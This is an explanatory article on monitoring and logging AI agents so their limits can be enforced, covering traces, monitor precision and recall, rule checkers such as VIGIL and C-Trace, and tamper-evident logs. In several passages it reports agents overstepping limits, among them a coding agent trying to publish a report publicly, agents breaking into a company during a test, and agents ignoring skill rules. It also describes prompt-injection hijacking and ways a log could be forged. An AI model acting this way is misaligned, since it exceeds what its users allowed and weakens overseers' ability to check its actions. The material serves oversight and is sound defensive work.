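# Monitoring and logging AI systems so that their limits can be enforced and improved

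## Why a limit that nobody observes cannot be enforced, tested or improved

Monitoring and logging an AI system means recording what it does, checking the records against stated rules, and telling someone who can act when the system nears or breaks a rule. The subject has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers and files. An agent may take many of those steps with nobody watching, so developers and users set limits. A limit is a stated rule about what an AI system, or the people running it, may do. For example, a limit may specify which networks an agent can reach or which actions need a person's approval.

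Some limits apply more to the people training a model than to the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. A developer may decide that the score must never depend on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. An engineer can break that limit with one wrong setting, and the model's behavior may not change immediately.

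In a more ordinary case, a company lets an agent answer support requests and prepare sales summaries but forbids it to send customer data outside the company. For that rule to be useful, five things have to happen: someone states the limit, software records the relevant events, a monitor detects when the agent breaks the limit, a person or program responds, and the owners of the limit revise it based on what happened.

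### From stating a limit to revising it

Even stating the limit takes some care. A ban on customer data leaving the company would also forbid sending customers their own invoices, which presumably nobody intended.

Recording produces a log, which is a stored record of events, each with a time, an actor, an action and a result. For the customer-data limit, the useful events are the agent's emails, uploads and web requests, with their destinations, and each time it opened customer files. An upload named "summary" looks harmless until someone sees the database query that filled it, so engineers link the events of one agent run, in order, into a trace. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) treat a trace as a sequence of steps, each with a tool's name, the arguments the agent gave it and the output it returned.

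Traces usually come from the same software that runs the agent. If that software records an upload to the internal drive but the file went elsewhere, nothing in the trace will show the error. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its monitors covered most kinds of failure using the agent's step records, but they could not detect a corrupted value that looked plausible without an external reference. An independent record provides such a reference because something other than the watched system writes it, such as a network gateway or the service that receives the upload.

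A monitor is a program, model or person that reads events to detect when the agent approaches or crosses the limit. An event that breaks the limit is a crossing, and one that comes close, such as a blocked attempt, is a near-miss (regulators have their own definitions). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near-miss by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude Code tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier, here a model that judges actions before they run, blocked the upload, and the software asked the user what to do next.

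A response usually begins with an alert, a message sent to a named person or team who should act on it. A page is an alert that needs immediate attention. The measure that matters at this step is detection delay, the time between a limit being crossed and someone who can act knowing about it. A monitor may flag an upload within a minute, but if the alert sits in a shared mailbox from Friday to Monday, the detection delay lasts the whole weekend. Even an alert that arrives may not stop anything, as in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

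If the same system kept no records, its agent could email a customer list to an outside address in March and the company might learn of it only in June, from an angry customer. Nobody would have acted in March because nothing set off an alert, and in June nobody could say which customers were on the list or whether the same thing had happened before. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), an entry in a well-known ranking of software security weaknesses, states that breaches cannot be detected without logging and monitoring. That is a slight overstatement, since the customer did detect this one, though three months late and by luck. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* gives the entry's newer name, "Logging & Alerting Failures", which has "Alerting" where the 2021 title had "Monitoring". Alerting matters because a stored record leads to no response if it prompts nobody to act.

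A company without a log also cannot measure how often its agent complies with a limit. To calculate that rate, it would need to count both the times the agent crossed the limit and the runs in which it could have done so. If managers have heard of no crossings, the agent may be staying within the limit, or it may be crossing it without anyone noticing.

To revise a limit, its owners need to know about permitted behaviour as well as violations. The customer-data limit may be too loose if the agent sends whole customer tables to an "internal" address that forwards to a contractor, or too strict if it stops those invoices. It may also be irrelevant, if the agent has no tool that reaches outside and the real danger is that it deletes records. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes the typical check as a function that returns 1 when some action breaks a fixed rule and 0 otherwise. An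 agent that used to send two files a week to an approved partner and now sends two hundred still gets a 0, so a log that holds only violations cannot show that a limit is too loose.

### Why a block still needs a record

The company need not wait for a leak. It could install a filter on its mail server that blocks any message carrying customer data to an outside address. This is prevention, because the filter acts before the message leaves, whether or not anyone is watching. Detection finds a breach during or after the event and relies on a response to deal with it. Prevention is clearly better here because leaked data cannot be recalled, and an engineer might fairly object that a good filter makes the log redundant.

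A safeguard that blocks actions also depends on observation. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people may rely on AI systems, states that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can decide only on information that it observes. For example, a filter that reads only email cannot stop an agent from pasting the customer list into a web form, because it never observes the form. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) applies the same restriction in a test of whether a block suits a rule. The event must be observable before it happens, the rule must be definite enough to decide whether the event breaks it, people must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a later review must come too late to help.

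A block that depends on more than the proposed action needs a record of what else has happened, so an engineer who builds one has already built much of a log. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a monitor called FORGE with two paths. One path records messages, tool calls, tool results and the possible dependencies between them. The other holds each proposed action, uses the recorded facts to check whether the policy allows it, and then releases or refuses it. Saving these decisions takes little extra work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) uses an agent's outgoing email as its example and calls for a signed, timestamped record of the action, the policy evaluation and the outcome, whether the message was allowed or blocked.

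Blocks fail, and a block that produces no record looks the same whether it works or not. In January 2026 Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot Chat, was summarising emails that users had labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes the company's advisory, in which Microsoft attributed the problem to a code fault that let the assistant pick up items in the Sent and Drafts folders. Customers had correctly set up data loss prevention rules that should have kept these emails from the assistant. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February but had not said how many organisations were affected. The detection delay began when Copilot processed the first labelled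 email, which may well have been before the first report.

TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That statement concerns the harm, and the block still failed. Microsoft had said in an earlier notice that the 2025 preview of this block supported neither alerts nor audit records. The notice covers the preview, so it does not explain what went wrong in 2026, but it does show that a vendor can release a block before providing any means of checking it.

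Checking a limit properly requires stored cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the classifier that refused the public upload. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company could test the classifier on those 52 only because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and the company had kept the session. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It could be even higher, because the sample excludes oversteps that nobody noticed.

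Records also show whether people bypass a limit. Claude Code's older default asked users to approve risky commands one at a time. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved 97% of these prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be narrower in a real office, since the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Based on these results, Anthropic made the classifier the default in August 2026.

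The number of refusals in a log does not show whether a block is stopping legitimate work. Anthropic cites one customer, the software company Gusto, where the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without hindering legitimate tasks. But the same figure could come from a classifier that stops leaks or from one that mostly obstructs legitimate work. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per tool call, about a third of 100-call sessions would include at least one false block if the errors were independent. Someone has to read a sample of the refusals to find out whether they were correct.

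### How many crossings a monitor finds

Two shares determine how much a monitor finds. Coverage is the share of all activity that the monitor sees. Recall is the share of real crossings, among the activity it sees, that it flags. If crossings are as common in watched runs as in unwatched ones, then

crossings detected = runs × crossing rate × coverage × recall

Suppose the company's agent completes 200,000 runs in a year and sends customer data outside the company in one of every 1,000, or 200 runs. A monitor with 40% coverage covers 80 of those runs, and with 75% recall it flags 60.

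The monitor also flags clean runs. Of the 80,000 monitored runs, 79,920 are clean, so a 1% false-alarm rate adds about 799 false flags.

| | Runs with a crossing | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and flagged | 60 | 799 |
| Watched, no flag | 20 | 79,121 |
| Not watched | 120 | 119,880 |

Precision, the share of a monitor's flags that are real crossings, is 60 out of 859, or about 7%. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the year's flags takes 143 hours. The monitor classifies 99% of clean runs correctly but still produces thirteen false flags for every true one, because clean runs outnumber crossings by 999 to 1.

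Measurements on real detectors give similar results. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read traces for signs that an attacker had hijacked the agent through text planted in a web page or file. One detector caught 77% of hijacked sessions and falsely flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. This problem was not apparent in the published evaluations they audited, because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The same detector's precision also varied with the type of clean session, from 0.117 when the clean sessions were plainly benign to 0.039 when all of them were hard cases that resembled attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines the same problem for agents that fail at their tasks. Its detector had a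 precision of at least 0.97 on a test pool in which 87% of runs were failures, but its precision is expected to drop to 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and to 0.06 when 1% do.

Lowering the false-alarm rate is therefore usually the best way to improve precision. In the example, raising recall from 75% to 100% lifts precision only to 9%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 43%. Full coverage would find 150 crossings instead of the current 60, but it would also produce about 2,000 false flags and would not change precision. Cutting false alarms can also mean missing more real oversteps. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic reports that the quick first stage wrongly blocks 8.5% of real calls and misses 6.6% of real oversteps. When a slower second stage rechecks what the first one flagged, false blocks fall to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%.

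Coverage deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the formula assumes that the share of runs watched is the same for runs with crossings as for all runs, and this is often false. Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside the project folder run without a classifier check, which is reasonable because they do little damage. But many users had also written rules that allow any Python or shell command, and under those rules the commands most able to cause harm would have bypassed the classifier. Anthropic's software now ignores such rules in auto mode. If the company in the example had watched 40% of its runs but only 10% of those with crossings, it would have detected 15 instead of 60.

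One can also run the arithmetic backwards, from flags to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. In the terms used here:

crossing rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The monitor flagged 859 of 80,000 runs, or 1.074%. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.74 gives 0.1%, which matches the true rate of one crossing per 1,000 runs. This method is unreliable when crossings are rare. If the company had wrongly put its false-alarm rate at 1.1%, the estimate would have been negative. It is safer to have people check the flags and count only the confirmed crossings. There were 60 of these, and dividing by coverage and recall again gives an estimate of 200 crossings.

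### What zero alerts prove

Suppose the monitor checks n runs and flags nothing. Let d be the chance that a run contains a crossing the monitor would flag, and assume that d is the same for every run and that runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a flag is then (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on d is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05 gives d ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

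The bound for 80,000 watched runs is 3.75 detectable crossings per 100,000 runs. The monitor misses a quarter of crossings, so the company must divide this bound by the monitor's recall of 0.75, which gives 5 per 100,000. The watched runs could therefore include as many as four crossings. The result applies to the 120,000 unwatched runs only if the company chose at random which runs to watch.

An absence of flags can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about 800 flags on 80,000 clean runs. If it raises none, the first thing to check is whether it is running. For a monitor that raises false alarms, the bound applies when reviewers have read every flag and confirmed that none was a real crossing.

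The upper bound that a test puts on an attack's success rate depends on how many of its trials are independent, which is easy to overlook. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through planted text succeeded with the classifier on. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeats of one scenario are likely to end alike. If they always did, the effective sample size would be 72 and the bound would be about 4%, compared with 0.4% for 720 independent trials.

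In practice, dividing by recall fails most badly, because few operators have measured recall. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate that marked each test conversation as passed or failed passed all 100. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as trouble with the step where the customer confirms an order. Catching none of 23 defects puts the gate's recall at no more than about 13%. Recall may even be zero, in which case the corrected bound is infinite. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not help either, because it works by scaling up the flag rate, which here is zero.

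A language model scored 220 conversations and noted suspected bugs in 125 of them. Its scoring form had no category for faults in orders or confirmations, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about such faults under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check, so the model's findings never reached anything that could act on them.

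This is one company's preprint about one agent, and its test conversations overrepresent the long exchanges in which the gate does worst, so its percentages will not apply to other systems. Other systems probably need the same remedy, which is for people to read some of the runs that the monitor passed. Even then, the number of defects they find is a minimum. When Zhang and colleagues gave two readers the same 80 conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other 9, and they agreed on 8.

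## Turning a written rule into a check on an agent's recorded actions

The gate's checks passed all 100 coffee-order conversations and missed every defect that people later confirmed. To write a check for a particular behaviour, an engineer needs a rule precise enough for software to apply and a log that contains every fact the rule depends on. The rule usually starts as a sentence in a policy document, such as "no message containing customer data leaves without prior approval".

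### What a log entry has to hold

That sentence refers to a message, a kind of data, a destination, an approval and an order of events. The log needs a field for each, plus a few that matter if someone later disputes the verdict.

| Field | Example | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:12 | Whether the approval came before the message |
| Agent and delegating user | Sales agent, working for Dana | Whose authority the agent was using |
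| Tool and arguments | Email tool, recipient, attachment | What the agent tried to do, and where the data would go |
| Data category | Customer data | Whether the limit applies at all |
| Rule version | Version 3 | Which wording was in force that day |
| Decision | Allowed or blocked | Whether this was a crossing or a near-miss |
| Approval | Approver and exact message | Whether the approval covers this message |
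| Resulting outside state | Mail server accepted the message | Whether the message really left |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but engineers can't work out from this general duty which fields they need to check a particular limit. *Auditable Agents* offers a way to identify those fields. It defines three possible verdicts when a log is checked against a rule: complied, violated or undecidable. It proves that if a rule needs a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict is undecidable however many entries the log contains. For example, if a log records every database call but omits the queries and the returned data, an auditor can see how busy the agent was but not whether it read customer records.

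A log can also omit whole steps. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell this run from one in which the agent kept rewording the message until it passed the check. Similarly, when one agent delegates a task to another that calls an outside service, the log often identifies only the second agent, so nobody can trace the call back to the person who asked for it.

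Most companies would rather adopt a standard set of fields than invent one. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does, already timestamps each step of a program and links the steps of one run. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* adds field names for AI systems, covering the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model, the messages in and out, and each tool call with its arguments and result. It has no field for the user who delegated the task, the category of data, the rule version, the decision to allow or block, or the approval. Its field for a tool's result holds what the tool returned after a successful call, which may differ from what happened in the outside system.

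A company can add its own fields, or borrow a user field from the project's general lists, but then its logs no longer match anyone else's. The standard is also still changing. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved the AI fields to a separate repository in June 2026, and that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Others have started to fill the gaps. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents that run on the Kubernetes platform, would record the rule that determined each outcome and whether the action was allowed or denied. Microsoft's own OpenTelemetry package has a record type for such decisions.

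### Checking an approval rule against five events

Software cannot apply the approval rule as written. Someone has to decide whether an upload counts as a message, whether a sales total computed from customer records still contains customer data, who may approve, and whether an approval covers one exact message or a whole conversation. Suppose the company decides that the rule covers emails to outside addresses, that totals are exempt, and that an employee must approve the exact message.

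The log stores a hash of each message to distinguish it from the others. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one character of the message changes the code. The hashes below are shortened to three characters.

| Event | Time | Actor | Action | Customer data? | Message hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Agent, for Dana | Reads the customer table | Yes | – |
| 2 | 10:04 | Agent, for Dana | Drafts an email to a partner with sales totals | No | 7c1 |
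| 3 | 10:09 | Dana | Approves the email | – | 7c1 |
| 4 | 10:11 | Agent, for Dana | Adds the customer table to the draft | Yes | e05 |
| 5 | 10:12 | Agent, for Dana | Asks the email tool to send the draft to the partner | Yes | e05 |

These are typed events: each has a kind, such as "approve" or "send", and named fields that a program can compare. The rule becomes a condition on every event *e*:

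send(*e*) and outside(*e*) and customer(*e*) ⇒ there is an earlier event *a* with approval(*a*) and message(*a*) = message(*e*)

The arrow means "implies", so any event that doesn't match the left-hand side satisfies the condition. Events 1, 2 and 4 send nothing, so they pass. Event 3 also passes, and the check records it as an approval of message 7c1. Event 5 sends message e05, which contains customer data, to an outside address, so the condition requires an earlier approval of e05. The only approval on record is for 7c1, so the condition fails at event 5 and the check reports a violation.

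Without the final equality, the check would find that Dana had approved something at 10:09 and allow the customer table to be sent. If the check runs before the email tool acts, the company can block event 5 and record a near-miss, but if it runs overnight on the stored log, it finds the crossing only after the partner has the table.

A filter that checks one message at a time cannot make this distinction. In a second run, Dana might approve the revised draft, e05, just before the agent sends it. The send request would be identical in both runs, with the same recipient, text and attachment. The filter must therefore treat both requests the same way, so it either blocks an email that Dana approved or releases one that she never saw. Better recognition of customer data would not help, since both messages contain the same data.

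An engineer could work around this by having the approval tool issue a signed token for the exact message, which the filter then verifies. This works because the token records the only past event that matters to the rule. A token would not work for a rule such as "no web request after the agent has read a customer file", because the agent would have to prove that it had *not* read one, so checking such a rule requires the trace.

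### VIGIL: from skill documents to solver queries

Writing these conditions by hand is slow, and agents increasingly use skills from outside suppliers. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and tools, and each one has its own written rules. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that automates most of the translation from written rules to conditions.

VIGIL first converts each raw tool call into a typed event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a shortened copy of the output. A file read becomes the same kind of event whether the agent used a shell command or a dedicated tool. A language model then translates each written rule into a small formal language with six ready-made forms, such as "A never happens", "A happens only after B" and "every A has a later B". The model may use only actions, argument names and values that occur in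 the run. Ordinary code checks each translation and reports any clause it cannot connect to the recorded events.

To decide whether a run breaks a rule, VIGIL uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver checks whether the facts of the trace conflict with the condition that the rule imposes. In the email example, the facts include "event 5 sends message e05" and "event 3 approves message 7c1". The rule requires an earlier approval of e05, but no event supplies one, so the run breaks the rule. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, and each condition belongs to one event. Here the set contains only the condition on event 5, so the operator can see which call to block.

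For a rule this simple, a short loop over the events would give the same result. The solver's advantage is that one procedure handles every rule and identifies the event that broke it. However, VIGIL can block actions only under some rules. It can check "A only after B" as soon as the agent proposes A, but it can check "every A has a later B" only when the run ends, which is too late to block anything.

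VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so it treats an event missing from the trace as not having happened and a condition on a missing field as false. In the email example, if event 3 lacked its message hash, no approval would match and VIGIL would block the email, which is annoying but safe. But if event 5 lacked its data category, the rule would not apply and the email would go out. An engineer who adopts this design should therefore make the fields that trigger a rule compulsory. *Auditable Agents* would class the rule as undecidable if the log never recorded such a field, and a cautious operator would then hold the email until someone had read it.

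Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which they had labelled 72 as violations and 80 as clean. Some runs came from an existing collection of agent runs. For the rest, they replayed tasks from a benchmark on malicious instructions hidden in skill files, using Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off. VIGIL had a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%.

| Monitor | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
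|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which allows or refuses single calls from a list | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to the pending action | 34 | 12 |

The gap between VIGIL and the two monitors that judge a pending call is what the email example would suggest. It almost disappears on two other benchmarks, where most violations show up in a single action. On one of them, VIGIL scored 96.3% and AgentSpec 96.0% on a measure that combines precision and recall. So the evidence favours checking traces when a rule concerns order or history, but gives little reason to prefer it when a rule simply bans a command.

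Results may well be worse in ordinary use. The test had only 72 violations, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. It also included only runs from the existing collection whose skill documents stated an enforceable rule, which left out the vague ones. VIGIL falsely flagged 10% of the clean runs, so if only 1% of runs broke a rule, rather than nearly half as in the test, its precision would fall to about 9%.

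Li and colleagues also measured how much the log's fields matter. They removed the step that extracts arguments from commands and scripts, so VIGIL still received each call but lost many of the values in it. The recall of VIGIL's formal check fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, below the 66.7% of the language model, which read the full log.

They then tried VIGIL on 216 runs with skills from companies such as Nvidia, Databricks and Anthropic. The agents worked inside a container where harmless stand-ins replaced external command-line tools and recorded the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed violations in 34 runs. These figures don't measure recall, which would also require checking the runs without alerts for violations.

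In one confirmed case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop immediately if a command-line tool was missing or older than a given version. The agent's version check did not return an acceptable result, but the agent continued with the deployment commands. In another case, an agent overwrote an existing file despite a rule against it. Some alerts exposed faults in the rules. Nvidia's skills set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after its evaluations failed. The agent had not broken Nvidia's rules, and the gap was found only by checking the trace against a stricter rule. Nvidia acknowledged the problem.

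### Four data-protection rules checked during a conversation

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, wrote their conditions by hand, for four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. Their monitor, C-Trace, uses six kinds of event: a user's message, the assistant's message, a tool call, a tool's reply, a consent and an erasure request. The company assigns each tool a purpose, such as support or marketing, and lists the categories of data that each purpose needs. C-Trace then checks four conditions:

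- Processing that relies on consent must follow a consent event for the same purpose.
- Every purpose must be one that the company has declared.
- A tool call may carry only the data its purposes need.
- After a person's erasure request, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

C-Trace takes consent events only from the application's own record, such as a ticked box. If a user writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday, C-Trace stores this as an ordinary message and still blocks the marketing email. It can also remove an unnecessary field from a call and let the rest proceed. It keeps one trace of the events it accepted and a separate audit trace that includes everything it blocked.

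The researchers tested four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. They wrote the bank agent themselves and based the other three on published ones. All four ran on the model GPT-4o mini, which the researchers configured never to refuse. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, divided equally among attempts to break the four conditions. Half were variations on a few requests for the forbidden action, and the other half opened with a published jailbreak prompt, followed by a request that named the tool. Each agent also handled 100 legitimate conversations, half of which looked suspicious.

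Without a monitor, every attempt to get the shop agent to send a marketing email without consent succeeded. With Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data in text, 98% still succeeded, since the absence of consent is visible only in the history. Presidio did much better against requests for unnecessary data, such as a birth date, which is visible in a single message. It cut the shop agent's violations of this kind from 80% to 24% in one set of dialogues and from 100% to 6% in the other.

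C-Trace let no violation through and raised no false alarm, but Kahani and colleagues make clear that the test's design makes this result less impressive. The test gave the monitor perfect labels for data categories, so applying the conditions took little more than looking things up. A separate program decided whether each attack had succeeded, but it read the same kind of trace and the same policy as the monitor.

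When the researchers deleted 10% of the labels at random, C-Trace missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. With half of the labels deleted, it missed up to 60%. Adding wrong labels at the 10% rate produced false alarms in up to 16% of legitimate conversations. The deletions did not affect the rule on undeclared purposes, because the purpose comes from the company's list of tools. Real labelling errors would probably cluster, for example on one format of account number, so a real monitor might miss the same kind of leak every time.

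### The delay that checking adds

A check that can block a call has to finish before the call goes ahead, so people will leave it on only if it is fast. *Auditable Agents* reports measurements from Aegis, a tool by the same research group that intercepts each call, scans its arguments, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

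Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and falsely flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even if the attacks were independent, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. The false alarms might be the bigger problem. At 1.2% per call, about 70% of 100-call runs would have at least one, again assuming independence, and a person may have to deal with each.

The other two monitors have very different timings, mostly because the researchers measured different things. C-Trace takes a median of 1.8 microseconds to evaluate its conditions for each event. VIGIL takes 4.38 seconds per trace, but the language model that translates the rules accounts for 92.5% of that, and the solver check takes 0.27 seconds. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse, which would remove most of the delay. It would also let a person read the translation before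 it blocked anyone's work.

### Logs that reveal tampering

All these checks assume that nobody has altered the log. In an ordinary database table, someone who wanted event 5 to look approved could change the hash in event 3 from 7c1 to e05, and the check would pass.

A hash-chained log makes this harder. Each entry stores a hash of the previous entry's hash combined with the new event:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

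Here *e*ᵢ is the new event, H is the hash function, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. To verify the log, a program recomputes each hash in order, starting from the first entry. If someone has changed event 3, the recomputed *h*₃ no longer matches the stored one. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

The chain alone does not prevent forgery. H is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can change event 3 and recompute *h*₃, *h*₄ and *h*₅, and the result will verify. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If someone deletes event 5, the first four entries still form a valid chain, and the log shows an agent that edited a draft and never sent it. The usual remedy is to copy the latest hash at short intervals to a system that the forger cannot change.

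| Change to the log | Does the chain alone reveal it? | With the latest hash kept elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits, removes or reorders entries in the middle | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edits an entry and recomputes all later hashes | No | Yes |
| Someone cuts off the last entries | No | Yes |
| The software never wrote the event | No | No |

The copy protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. With hourly copies, a forger can still remove up to an hour of events.

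Digital signatures are another protection. *Auditable Agents* ranks signed records above plain hash chains because an outsider can verify a signed record without trusting the system that produced it. Aegis, for instance, signs its chained records. But if the signing key is stored on the machine that runs the agent, whoever controls that machine can sign a false history. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with processors that keep a program's memory private even from the cloud company that owns the machine. Its system, Omega, runs agents at the lowest privilege level and puts the policy checks and the action log at a higher level, where the agents can't reach them.

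Cryptography cannot help with the last row of the table. A chain can prove that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything the agent did.

### When the record is wrong or the rule is vague

At least three sources could show what happened at event 5. In its closing message, the agent might tell Dana that it sent the sales totals. The software that runs the agent recorded a call to the email tool with a particular attachment. The mail server recorded what it delivered. The agent's message is the weakest evidence because it comes from the model whose behaviour is in question, which may have misread the result or be following instructions that an attacker planted.

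Records of tool calls are much better, but they don't show what happens inside a tool. One of VIGIL's three misses involved a script called secure_archive.py. The rule required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The script did both with no check between them, and the command that was supposed to set a password had no effect. The trace showed only a single call to a script whose name suggested secure archiving. To catch this, a monitor would have to watch the files or open the finished archive.

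This is why it helps to keep independent records and compare them with the agent's log. If each tool call carries an identifier that the receiving service also stores, a program can match the two lists. A call that appears only in the agent's log may have failed. It is more worrying if the service recorded a call that is missing from the log, because this means something acted through a route the log does not cover.

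Matching records in this way has considerable drawbacks. Clocks differ between systems, and one call may produce two deliveries after a retry, so the matching generates false alarms. Outside services may not share their records. Fuller logs also create a second store of sensitive data. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, tool arguments and tool results may all contain it. A company can keep only the hash of each message, which is enough to match an approval to a send. But if the company later finds that its labeller missed a type of customer data, it can no longer search the old messages for that data.

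Better records do not solve the problem of vague rules. *Auditable Agents* limits its claims to rules that a machine can check, and gives a ban on disclosing information that "could identify the customer" as an example of a rule that a machine can't check. A job title and a town might identify one person but not another, and no field in the log shows whether they do.

Even fairly precise rules can lose part of their meaning when they are translated into checks. One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. C-Trace's consent condition, as Kahani and colleagues write it, requires only that a consent event came earlier. If a customer agreed on Monday and withdrew on Tuesday, the condition would still be met on Wednesday, although the GDPR allows people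 to withdraw consent. The researchers wrote the policy in three different languages and found that the versions gave the same result on every trace they compared. That is good evidence against programming slips, but a mistaken reading of the law would appear in all three versions.

A language model can instead read the whole trace and judge it against the written rule, as OpenAI does when monitoring its own coding agents. Such a judge can interpret words like "identify" and "bulk". In the VIGIL test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms than the formal monitor but missed a third of the violations, even though those rules were comparatively clear. A model judge also costs money on every run, its verdicts may change when the developer updates it, and it reads text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

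At least for rules about order, it is better to have a model or other classifier label the events and fixed code check their order. The model might judge whether an email contains customer data, for example, and the code would check whether approval came first. This keeps the uncertain part small enough to test on its own, for example by comparing the model's labels with people's on a sample of emails. The judgement itself can still be difficult. When Kahani and colleagues gave a model the text of the GDPR and asked it to assess transcripts of violations, it agreed with their own program on 99% of the cases about unnecessary data and on 71% of those about consent. They attribute the difference to real ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel needs consent. The company has to resolve that ambiguity before anyone can write the condition.

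## Warning before a limit is reached: error budgets, alert thresholds and dashboards

A check like the approval rule evaluates one event at a time. A company whose agents take thousands of actions an hour also has to decide how many blocked actions are normal and how many justify waking someone. Operators of large websites face a similar problem, since some requests always fail. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, published a method for handling this problem, which monitoring vendors such as Splunk have adopted.

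### Error budgets and burn rate

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a service-level objective (SLO), a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The error budget is the failure that the target allows, here 0.1% of requests. The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the allowed rate. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up its budget exactly when the 30 days end.

Suppose a company applies this to its agents and sets a target that its policy check should deny at most 0.1% of their actions over 30 days. The agents take 1,000,000 actions in that time, or about 1,389 an hour, so the budget is 1,000 denials. One afternoon the denial rate rises to 1.44%:

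burn rate = 1.44% ÷ 0.1% = 14.4

That is 20 denials an hour. Each hour uses 2% of the budget, and the whole budget would last 50 hours.

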